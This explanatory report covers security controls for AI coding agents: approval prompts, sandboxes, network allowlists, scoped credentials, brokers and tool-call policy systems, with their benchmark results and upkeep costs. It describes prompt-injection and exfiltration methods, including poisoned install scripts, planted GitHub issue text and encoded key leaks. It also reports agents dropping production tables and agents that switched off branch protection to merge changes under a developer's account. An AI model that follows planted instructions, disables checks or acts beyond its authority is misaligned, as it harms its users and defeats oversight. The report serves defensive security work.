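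The answers describe what people believe about themselves. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, who faced a different situation, refused a dangerous command. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities, and may have had stronger views on permissions than most developers. Survey respondents also had to choose mainly from answers the researchers had drawn from the interviews.

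More than half of the respondents wanted lasting records of what an agent had done, and a similar share wanted finer control over what it could access. One wrote that they would not have to watch an agent constantly if it were limited to selected folders and tools.

### Rules that users write themselves

Yan tested whether people do better when they set such limits in advance. The 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. They all saw the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

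One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
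|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. Participants in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unrequested action involving it without stopping any required one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule.

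The second group's results are also discouraging. The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants for approval, and they still approved nearly half. They saw far fewer prompts than the first group but were no stricter. In such a short session, tiredness from too many prompts can't fully explain this. Some of the actions may have looked helpful.

Yan's participants weren't developers and faced no real consequences. The four rules may also have been too broad, since "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. The gap between the first and third groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the second and third did not. The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because the third group saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask". Yan also added participants to that group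 after the initial random assignment, though the pattern was the same without them.

Participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between the groups. The people who let the most unrequested actions through felt about as much in control as everyone else.

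## What do technical limits prevent, and what do they cost?

An organisation can depend less on people's approvals if software limits what an agent's actions can reach.

In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that a model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, which an attacker can exploit, whereas an operating system applies a rule the same way every time. But the right rule is hard to write because it depends on the request. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, so the agent needs to open one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything in GitLab.

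Suppose the invoicing developer asks her agent to upgrade the library that produces PDF invoices and then run the tests. The agent has to download the new version, install it (which compiles part of the library), run some tests against a shared test database, and push a branch. Outsiders wrote the library and its install script, so installing a poisoned release would run malicious code on her laptop. Each of the limits below would stop part of the attack, but some would also stop the upgrade.

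### File and process sandboxes

A sandbox makes the operating system check the files that a command tries to use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, which keeps a command and any program it starts from changing files outside the working folder. A poisoned install script therefore couldn't alter the developer's thirty other repositories or add itself to the programs that run when she logs in. The sandbox also limits the damage from accidents, such as a clean-up command that runs in the wrong folder.

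A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out an SSH key it had read, and one free to change any file could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt. The figure comes from the product's maker and measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. Fewer prompts may still help security, since Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands more often when they had seen few prompts before.

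Technical limits need upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. For example, if a PDF library starts keeping its fonts in a folder outside the project, its installation fails until someone allows access to that folder.

Programs outside a sandbox may later run files that the agent has changed, as OpenAI warns about Codex. Anthropic's 2025 claim that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" is therefore too strong. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) lists several ways this can happen. A code editor may run a task from a settings file when the developer opens the folder. It may also find a virtual environment, a folder holding one project's own Python and libraries, and start the copy of Python inside. An agent that replaces this copy gets its code run without breaking the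 sandbox. Code that the agent adds to an ordinary test also runs the next time the developer tests her work. No file rule can tell a good edit to a test from a bad one, so someone has to review the change.

### Lists of permitted network destinations

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards their traffic. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list and prompts the user about new ones. If the list contains only the package registry, the poisoned install script can't send the payment provider's key to a server the attacker has set up.

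Such a list also blocks ordinary work. It can stop the installation of packages that download a compiled component from their maker's own site, and it can block access to the test database, which is on an internal address. A developer who runs into several of these failures in a morning has a reason to approve broad entries.

Approving a domain can also allow more than intended. In demonstrations, PromptArmor got data out of both Antigravity and Cowork through approved domains, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted network paths. Commey tested stricter checks that also cover the port (which identifies a service on a machine) and every redirect. Without these checks, one attack reached a different service on an approved host, and another followed a redirect from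 an approved site to an internal one.

Even an exact list doesn't control what a message contains. Commey's system scans outgoing requests for text in the format of a key. It missed one key that the attack had encoded in Base64 and another split between two requests. Commey suggests either tracking data from its source file or never giving one session both secrets and a way to send them out.

### When the permitted connection has broad authority

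A sandbox controls what a program does on one machine, but it has little effect on how another company's server responds to the program's requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an assistant that logs in to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

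If the agent in Invariant's demonstration had run in a sandbox that could read one folder and contact only GitHub, the attack would still have worked. The sandbox's proxy would have let through both the request for the private code and the request to publish it, because both went to GitHub.

The file limits wouldn't have applied, because the private code was on GitHub's servers and not on the laptop. Removing GitHub from the list would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from reading the issues. To block the attack and still let the agent read issues, the organisation has to narrow the token's permissions or check what each request to GitHub would do.

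### Credentials limited to one task

As Parkinson and colleagues note, GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and are limited to specific repositories and permissions. Limiting the token's scope in this way would have prevented Invariant's attack, but the one-hour expiry alone would not have.

A narrow token fails when the work needs access that the token doesn't grant. If the user's next task is to repair a failing build, the agent needs permission to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository. For the library upgrade, a one-hour token for the invoicing repository is usually enough. But if the tests take 70 minutes, the agent needs a new token to push its branch.

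Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" to handle these changes. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others, up to a maximum that the owner has set. Each loan ends automatically and uses up a budget that refills over time. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

cost per minute = (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions) ÷ (1 − φ)

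Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The symbol φ (phi) stands for the share of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two that the session has acquired.

In their example, the agent has already read public issues, which are untrusted input, so φ is 1/3. Borrowing permission to read a public repository's code costs 1 ÷ 2/3, or 1.5 units a minute. Write permission adds a second property, the ability to change something outside the session, and raises the price for reading and writing together to 4 ÷ 1/3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that borrowed both for 20 minutes would pay 240 units. One that read first, borrowed write permission for only the last six minutes and then returned both would pay 93, including the surcharge. The agent can see these prices, so it could choose the cheaper plan.

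An agent can't gain the third property, whatever its budget. In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent take temporary read access to private repositories, one a minute. The budget allows eight and blocks the ninth. The agent then can't open a public pull request, because the system has recorded that the session read private code. This block continues after the access expires, since the model still has what it read.

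The same rule would stop a developer with a good reason to move private code into a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception. The budget covers only permissions the system has issued, so it doesn't apply to an SSH key the agent finds on the disk. Parkinson and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate the idea and ran no experiment with a model, so nobody yet knows whether agents would respond to the weights or finish as many tasks.

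### A broker that uses the key for the agent

Malware can still copy a short-lived key. A broker avoids this by holding the key itself and carrying out permitted requests for the agent.

Anthropic uses a broker for Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's machines. Inside the sandbox, Git has a credential that works only with the broker. When the agent pushes code, the broker checks this credential and confirms that the push goes to the branch chosen for the session. If both checks pass, it attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. A malicious install script in the sandbox couldn't steal the GitHub token or push to the main branch. But while the session lasted, it could add malicious code to the permitted branch, and a reviewer would have to notice it. The restriction would also stop any task that needed to push to a second branch.

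A broker can keep confidential data from the model too. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe an agent that sends an invoice to an approver. The system works as follows:

1. The broker stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference, "INV_42", with a short summary of the supplier, amount and due date.
2. The agent proposes sending INV_42 to a particular address.
3. A policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice.
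4. A separate program checks that nothing has changed since the approval, replaces the reference with the real invoice and sends it.

If a planted instruction changes the recipient after step 3, the last program rejects the change. The agent also can't leak parts of the invoice that it never received. However, the summaries can include up to 512 characters from each text field, so they could still reveal a password near the start of a message.

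This design suits an agent that moves documents better than one that edits code, because nobody could repair a rounding function from a reference to the file and a summary of it. It also places both the sensitive data and the power to act in the broker's components, so an attacker would gain more by compromising those than by compromising the agent.

### Rules for each tool call

Sandboxes check files and addresses, but an organisation can also check an agent's requests to its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules about a tool's name and the values passed to it. For example, a rule may let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any request that no rule allows.

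In Progent, a model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work goes on. Because planted text could influence this model, a separate program uses formal logic to check whether each change would allow anything the current rules block. If it would, a person has to approve the change; otherwise Progent applies it automatically. In one test, 6% of changes needed approval.

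That test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed ordinary tasks about as often with Progent as without it. They had the system accept every widening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

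*Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent with handwritten rules on AgentDojo and again recorded no successful attacks. The agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks under attack. The paper compared Progent with another defence, so the results don't show how many more tasks an unrestricted agent would have completed.

Rules of this kind are weaker for coding agents, which do much of their work through a single tool that runs commands. A rule that lets this tool start Python has the same weakness as a standing approval for Python. Progent also can't check an agent's built-in tools when a user installs Progent as a separate proxy, although developers can cover those tools by building Progent into the agent.

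### Mandatory access rules

Progent's rules change with the task, whereas under mandatory access control an administrator labels programs and data and sets rules that apply to every task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents in a system called SEAgent.

SEAgent labels each tool according to what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. It also records which tools and agents have passed information to one another. Under one rule, an agent that has received unchecked information from outside may not use a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. The agent can't avoid this rule by asking a second agent to make the change, because SEAgent also tracks information passed between agents.

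On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an agent with no defence and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on performance with a different benchmark, API-Bank, which tests whether an agent calls the right tools with the right values. With SEAgent's memory system switched on, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The loss was concentrated in tasks that needed two tools, where correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. In a version of the benchmark that didn't use the memory system, SEAgent did better than the undefended agent on some groups of tasks and worse on others.

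That version produced two false alarms. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that an administrator could prevent these alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let an attacker's edits influence sensitive actions.

Coding agents would run into this problem constantly. The invoicing agent starts from a customer's complaint, which is unchecked information from outside, and then changes code. If the administrator labelled repository edits as moderately sensitive, the rule would block the bug fix. It would also block the library upgrade once the agent had read the release notes on the maker's website. Labelling edits as harmless and only pushes as sensitive would let the agent prepare the change for a person to push.

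### Designs that track where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools to use and in what order. A second model extracts values from the untrusted material but can't call tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks this before passing it to a tool.

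If a user asks to send Ben the total of the latest invoice, the program finds the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to him. An instruction in the invoice to email the customer list has no effect, because the program contains no such step. A related design, FIDES, labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is and keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, but someone has to label the sources first.

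An attacker may still be able to change a value used in a planned step. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL on a scenario in which a homeowner asks an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. Text planted in the message supplied the attacker's ID instead. CaMeL carried out the planned steps in the right order but gave the attacker access.

Planning ahead also limits the work an agent can do. A developer who asks why totals are one cent off can't expect the model to plan every step before it has read the code. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the design assumes tools with a clear meaning. "Send this file to Ben" has one, but "run the tests" could do almost anything, depending on what the tests contain.

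Ma and Schmid ran CaMeL, Progent and their own SecureClaw on the same 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Progent and SecureClaw each lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about nine percentage points. Under attack, however, both completed more tasks than the undefended agent, presumably because fewer attacks disrupted them.

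The undefended agent and SecureClaw used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model than those in current coding tools. Ma and Schmid had to adapt Progent and CaMeL to fit the benchmark and don't say which model they used in those runs, so the defences may not explain all of the difference. SecureClaw was also helped by a feature that turns references back into the exact text the benchmark expects. In further runs, it completed 55 of the 97 ordinary tasks with this feature and 45 without it.

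A defence that stops every attack in a fixed set may also fail against new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter that tries to detect planted instructions. The filter stopped all the standard AgentDojo attacks but reduced success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. When *AutoDojo* generated attacks for this system, 8.2% succeeded. Filters are easier to fool than fixed rules, but the defences in the table were also tested only against a fixed set of attacks.

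### Checking the file and not its name

None of those benchmarks consists of coding work. Commey tested attacks on coding tools and traced many of the known ones to the same mistake, in which a check approves a name but the program acts on something else. For example, a harmless-looking "config.txt" can be a link to ".env", the file where a project keeps its passwords. A rule that protects ".env" by name wouldn't block this, and a developer who approved reading "config.txt" would unknowingly let the tool read the passwords.

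Commey's macOS prototype, ZTAC, puts the agent in a sandbox where it can contact only a broker. The broker follows any link to the real file, decides whether the agent may use that file, and checks again when opening it. Each approval applies to one use of that file, and the reviewer sees the file's real name. Programs that the broker starts run in a second sandbox with the same file rules.

The tests used 74 scripted attacks and no model, on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the agent. Separate tests measured ordinary work on a small Python project, using 46 single operations and seven longer workflows.

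| Limits | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list with a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox probably did worse in this test than it would in practice. Eleven of the attacks targeted approvals and a system of signed requests, which that set-up lacked, so it could not have stopped them. It failed to stop 45 of the other 63. It was also an approximation of commercial sandboxes, not a real product. But it stopped none of the eight attacks that planted a file for another program to run later, which supports the objection to Anthropic's claim of full isolation.

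ZTAC's result depends partly on the reviewer. If the reviewer had approved all 14 held attacks, up to 16 attacks could have succeeded. The reviewer had to answer eight prompts during the 46 ordinary operations, and Commey didn't study how well people judge such prompts.

Commey also wrote the attacks as well as the defence, and found eight flaws in ZTAC while doing so. One flaw let the agent get approval to commit a typo fix, then add a file containing a back door before committing. ZTAC now cancels an approval if the content to be committed has changed since it was approved. Someone who hadn't built the system might find other flaws.

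The slowdown was minor, at about 4 milliseconds for a simple request. The three workflows that failed were creating a virtual environment, running a build that starts other programs, and committing changes with a Git shortcut that skips the usual selection of files. The agent can avoid the shortcut by selecting the files first, but many software projects can't be built without starting other programs.

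### The library upgrade under three levels of restriction

The table applies these limits to the constructed task. In the middle column, the agent runs in a command sandbox that allows network access only to the package registry, and a broker pushes to one branch. The last column uses ZTAC's rules.

| Step | Developer's unrestricted session | Sandbox and broker | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of libraries | Works | Works | Works |
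| Download the new version | Works | Works | **Stops:** the package manager has no network access |
| Install and compile it | Works | Works | Would stop, because programs can't start others |
| Run tests that need only the project | Works | Works | Would work if the tests start no other programs |
| Run tests on the shared database | Works | **Stops:** the database isn't on the list | Would stop, because tests have no network access |
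| Push the branch | Works, to any repository she can change | Works, to one branch | Would stop, because Git has no network access |

In the unrestricted session, the agent finishes the upgrade. If the new version contains malicious code, its install script can read the payment provider's key and send it anywhere.

With the sandbox and broker, the agent installs the library but can't complete the tests, which need the shared database. The developer could add that database to the network list, but the install script could then reach it too. A temporary database inside the sandbox, filled with invented invoices, would let the tests run without that connection. The sandbox's default settings also let commands read the payment key. Many package registries accept uploads from anyone with an account, so a script could publish the key in a new package. A company can prevent this by blocking access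 to the key or by using an internal copy of the registry that allows only downloads.

Under ZTAC, the agent cannot download the library. Someone could install it beforehand and give the agent the prepared project folder. The agent could then adapt the invoicing code, run the simpler tests and ask for approval to commit, while the build pipeline handled the database tests and the push. But the poisoned install script would now run during the preparation, before the agent's limits applied, so that step would need its own sandbox.

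## What continuing security work does broad access create?

Technical limits need upkeep as software changes. The access they restrict also needs upkeep, because developers add connectors, staff change jobs, and keys still work after their projects end.

### The recurring tasks

In July 2026, Microsoft published guidance on running agents of all kinds, including those that work in code repositories. It advises companies to give each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose, and to plan from the start how they will replace its credentials and shut it down. The table shows how a large company might divide this work. In a small company, one person may do all of it.

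| Task | Who usually does it | When it comes round again |
|---|---|---|
| List agents, connectors and keys | Security team, with each department's help | When anyone adds an agent or a connector |
| Name an owner for each agent | The department that uses it | When the owner leaves or changes jobs |
| Review permissions | The owner decides, and the identity team runs the review | Every few months, and when the agent's job changes |
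| Replace keys | Platform team | On a schedule, and after a suspected leak |
| Keep logs that name the agent and the person | Security operations, the team that watches for attacks | Continuously |
| Withdraw access | Identity team, prompted by human resources or a project manager | When a person leaves or a project ends |

Microsoft gives an example of why one access review isn't enough. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so somebody grants it write access, usually more than the job needs, and nobody reconsiders the role. Microsoft also recommends reviewing all of an agent's permissions together, because permissions combine.

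Withdrawing access is harder when an agent runs on an employee's login. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports findings from Nudge Security, which monitors its customers' use of AI tools. Agents that employees build often use the builder's credentials, and may keep the same access when the builder changes roles. If Ruth had built an overnight agent on her login, closing her account would stop the agent, so her old team would have a reason to ask to keep it open.

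Microsoft advises companies to rehearse withdrawing an agent's access by disabling its identity, replacing its credentials and undoing its changes. The rehearsal should include agents in the middle of a task. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), some organisations can cancel a credential immediately but need longer to end the session using it.

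### Who does the work and who gains

Suppose the payments team is allowed to let its coding agent read production logs. Its bugs get fixed sooner. The identity team has to review the permission every quarter, and security operations has to store and watch more records, but neither gets credit for the fixed bugs. The payments team knows best which access it could do without, but it has little reason to give any up.

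Companies also disagree about who should do this work. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey in which security, development, engineering and IT teams shared responsibility for agents' logins and access, and some organisations had no identifiable owner for it. Woollacott's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, which is probably about the same survey, reports that only 9% of respondents named the identity team as the main owner.

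A company could let each permission expire unless the team that requested it renews it, which would shift some of the work to the teams that benefit from the access. A payments team, for example, would then have to justify its access every few months. But people who renew dozens of permissions may do it by reflex, as they do with approval prompts.

Developers do some of the continuing work themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 83% thought agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files and sessions, as very or extremely demanding. Half of the respondents reported both.

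### Two dropped tables and a closed alert

Security teams organise much of their work around alerts. A monitoring system flags an unusual action, and someone investigates and closes the alert. The August position paper *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) argues that this method misses dangerous combinations of access and settings.

In one example, three developers on a team at an unnamed organisation had turned off their agents' approval prompts to work faster. Their development environments also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and everything in it, on production systems. Both times, the developer had recently made the table as a scratch table and intended to rebuild it. Reviewers found that the commands were authorised and that no production data had been lost.

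If a monitoring system had raised an alert for each command, a reviewer could correctly have closed both alerts. But the agents would still have had the same credentials and no approval prompts. Nothing in the set-up distinguished a scratch table from the customer table, so the next debugging task could have deleted something important, or done damage with a different command that an alert rule for `DROP TABLE` would miss. The third agent had the same access but hadn't run a destructive command, so it might never have appeared in the alert queue.

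Salomon and colleagues call this kind of exposure an "agentic posture vulnerability". It exists when a lasting arrangement lets an agent cause a serious effect during work the organisation expects of it, and either the effect exceeds the agent's mandate, a required check is missing, or the organisation couldn't reconstruct what happened well enough to control the agent. In the example, the commands matched the developers' work, but the agents could reach the production data without an independent check.

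The paper's title refers to CVE identifiers, which security teams use to track publicly disclosed flaws in products. A supplier can fix such a flaw with a new version. Here every product could have worked as documented, leaving the supplier nothing to repair. The organisation would have to fix the combination itself, and the paper proposes five steps:

1. **Discover and validate.** The security team compares the agents' settings, credentials, session records and database logs, and confirms that the agents can delete production tables.
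2. **Scope and assign.** It lists all three developers' configurations, establishes since when each has combined disabled approvals with production access, and names owners for the platform, identity and database controls.
3. **Decide.** The owners fix the exposure, reduce it, or accept it for a fixed period, with a named person responsible and a review date.
4. **Change the posture.** The agents get read-only access to production by default. A developer can request more for a limited time, and any command that changes the database's structure needs separate authorisation.
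5. **Verify closure.** The team tests every affected configuration again and records that the command is now blocked or needs independent approval.

After step 4, a developer who wants a scratch table in production has to request access or build the table elsewhere. That will slow some debugging, and the organisation may decide in step 3 to keep the access to avoid the delay. The record would then at least show who accepted the risk and when they must reconsider it.

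Companies already track unsafe configurations in similar ways, and Salomon and colleagues don't claim to have discovered a new kind of weakness. They expect a lasting record to result in more exposures being assigned an owner, more verified fixes and fewer repeats than alerts alone. They suggest experiments to test this but report no results. They also acknowledge that the method is limited in practice because agents can find new tools and credentials while they work. The retest in step 5 covers only the routes the team knows about.

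All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents and would benefit if companies adopted this kind of tracking. They haven't released the records behind the example, so outsiders can't check it, and one example doesn't show how common such exposures are. Their argument about alerts depends less on the example, since a company can check whether its own agents have production credentials and run with approvals disabled.

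### Anthropic's account of its own controls

Clinton's August 2026 article describes how Anthropic, which relies heavily on agents, divides this work. Its developers write code on remote virtual machines, where agents can contact only approved network destinations. If those destinations exclude production databases, an agent can't connect to one the way the agents in Salomon and colleagues' example did.

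Anthropic also sorts its code by risk. Some codebases require strict human approval. For others, several agents with narrow assignments review each change, and people later examine a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Anthropic records each automated approval in its central security log, along with the evidence the agents used. A new reviewing agent starts in "shadow mode", where a person must approve its comments, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it.

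This system needs upkeep too. Clinton warns that it degrades if the agents' instructions go out of date or nobody samples their decisions.

The article reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also estimates that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The first two figures measure output and review activity, and the estimate covers bugs that were already known. Clinton doesn't report how often the reviewing agents approve harmful changes or raise false alarms, what share of approvals people sample, or how many attacks the network limits have stopped.

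He also gives no staffing or cost figures, except to say that one early tool for assessing the risks of planned projects saved most of the application security team's time. He expects total spending on scanning to rise with the volume of code.

Checking automated approvals takes more work as the number of merges grows, unless the organisation samples a smaller share or checks faster. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. If agents had approved half of these changes, and people had checked 1% of those approvals for ten minutes each, the checks would have taken about two hours a day in May and 25 hours a day in September. Anthropic hasn't published the real proportions.

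The growth also led Anthropic to replace the system that stores its code. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes the company as saying that seven people built the new system, a code review tool and several related systems, and moved everything over in five months. The related systems include one that manages access to the code. Such staffing figures are rare, but this one doesn't show how many people now maintain the permissions.

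Microsoft and Anthropic agree that each agent should have its own identity and minimal permissions. Microsoft puts more weight on managing that identity over time, with regular access reviews, new approval when an agent's job changes, and practice in revoking access. Clinton's article focuses on checking code and containing agents, and doesn't say how often Anthropic reviews their permissions. Microsoft's guidance has no measurements of its own, so it can't show which practices prevent the most harm or which a company could safely skip.

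### Approval records at a three-person team

A company with complete logs may still be unable to tell who made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London start-up preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its security controls. Manji led its engineering team of three and directed many Claude Code sessions that used his GitHub account.

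From 3 October, GitHub allowed a change into the main branch only after someone other than its author had approved it. All 263 changes merged by 16 October, apart from automatic library updates, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was submitting Manji's decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. He didn't record which approvals were his own decisions, so an auditor would see 71 ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

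Manji's account could also change the protection rules. Before 3 October, agents had repeatedly used the account to switch off enforcement, merge changes and switch enforcement back on. He wrote 45 standing instructions to try to correct the agents' behaviour, but software fully enforced only 3 of them.

The team could recover some of this history because it still had the session transcripts. Claude Code deletes these after about 30 days, so they went back only to mid-September. A company that needs them for investigations has to copy them elsewhere within that time.

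Some of the checking is easy to automate. Manji wrote a procedure that confirms, for each merge, that the approval and the tests came first and applied to the exact version merged. Checking 786 pull requests took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run the procedure on a schedule. It can't establish who made each decision, so Manji proposes giving agents their own identities and counting only approvals from accounts that people control.

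Three days after the study period ended, Manji's agents were still using his account. The case shows that a team can know about a weakness and measure it carefully without having fixed it. It covers one small team, and Manji used AI assistance to write the paper, which is about his own account.

### How many organisations do the work

Most figures on how many organisations do this work come from companies that sell products for it. Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write its questions. Gravitee,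 which sells an agent management platform, surveyed 900 technology leaders and reported the results in a press release, *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026).

| Practice | Share of organisations | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a list of their agents | Under 25% | Postman |
| Review agents' permissions | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Have a named person accountable for agents' behaviour | Under 10% | Gravitee |
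| Can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days ago | About 12% | Gravitee |
| Can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% | Gravitee |
| Have a process for retiring an agent | 9% | Postman |

The high figure for permission reviews is less reassuring than it looks, because a review can't cover agents the organisation doesn't know about. In the past year, 82% of organisations in the same survey had found agents they hadn't known about.

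Survey answers also depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. The share of organisations that give agents their own identities is 17% in Gravitee's survey, about a third in Postman's and 36% in the survey on who owns agent access. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of organisations can audit every agent action, about four times the share that told Gravitee they could reconstruct an agent's work from a month earlier. Some companies may keep good logs for only a few weeks, or respondents may have understood "audit" loosely.

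The nearest independent evidence is a survey by Wu and other university researchers. In it, 53% of developers said they restricted agents' access, but only 20% said they logged or audited agents' actions. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and many were freelancers, so the results don't show how many organisations take either precaution.

No independent figures seem to exist for the staff or money this work requires. The closest figure comes from a survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, cited in a contributed article, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026). On average, 6% of security budgets went to risks from AI agents. That figure covers agents in general and doesn't separate recurring tasks from software purchases.

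A company can roughly estimate the time it needs for access reviews from its own records. Suppose it has 120 agents with three connectors each, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each connector every quarter. The reviews take 360 hours a year, or nine 40-hour weeks, not counting time spent replacing keys or investigating alerts. If each agent had only the one connector it used regularly, the reviews would take 120 hours.
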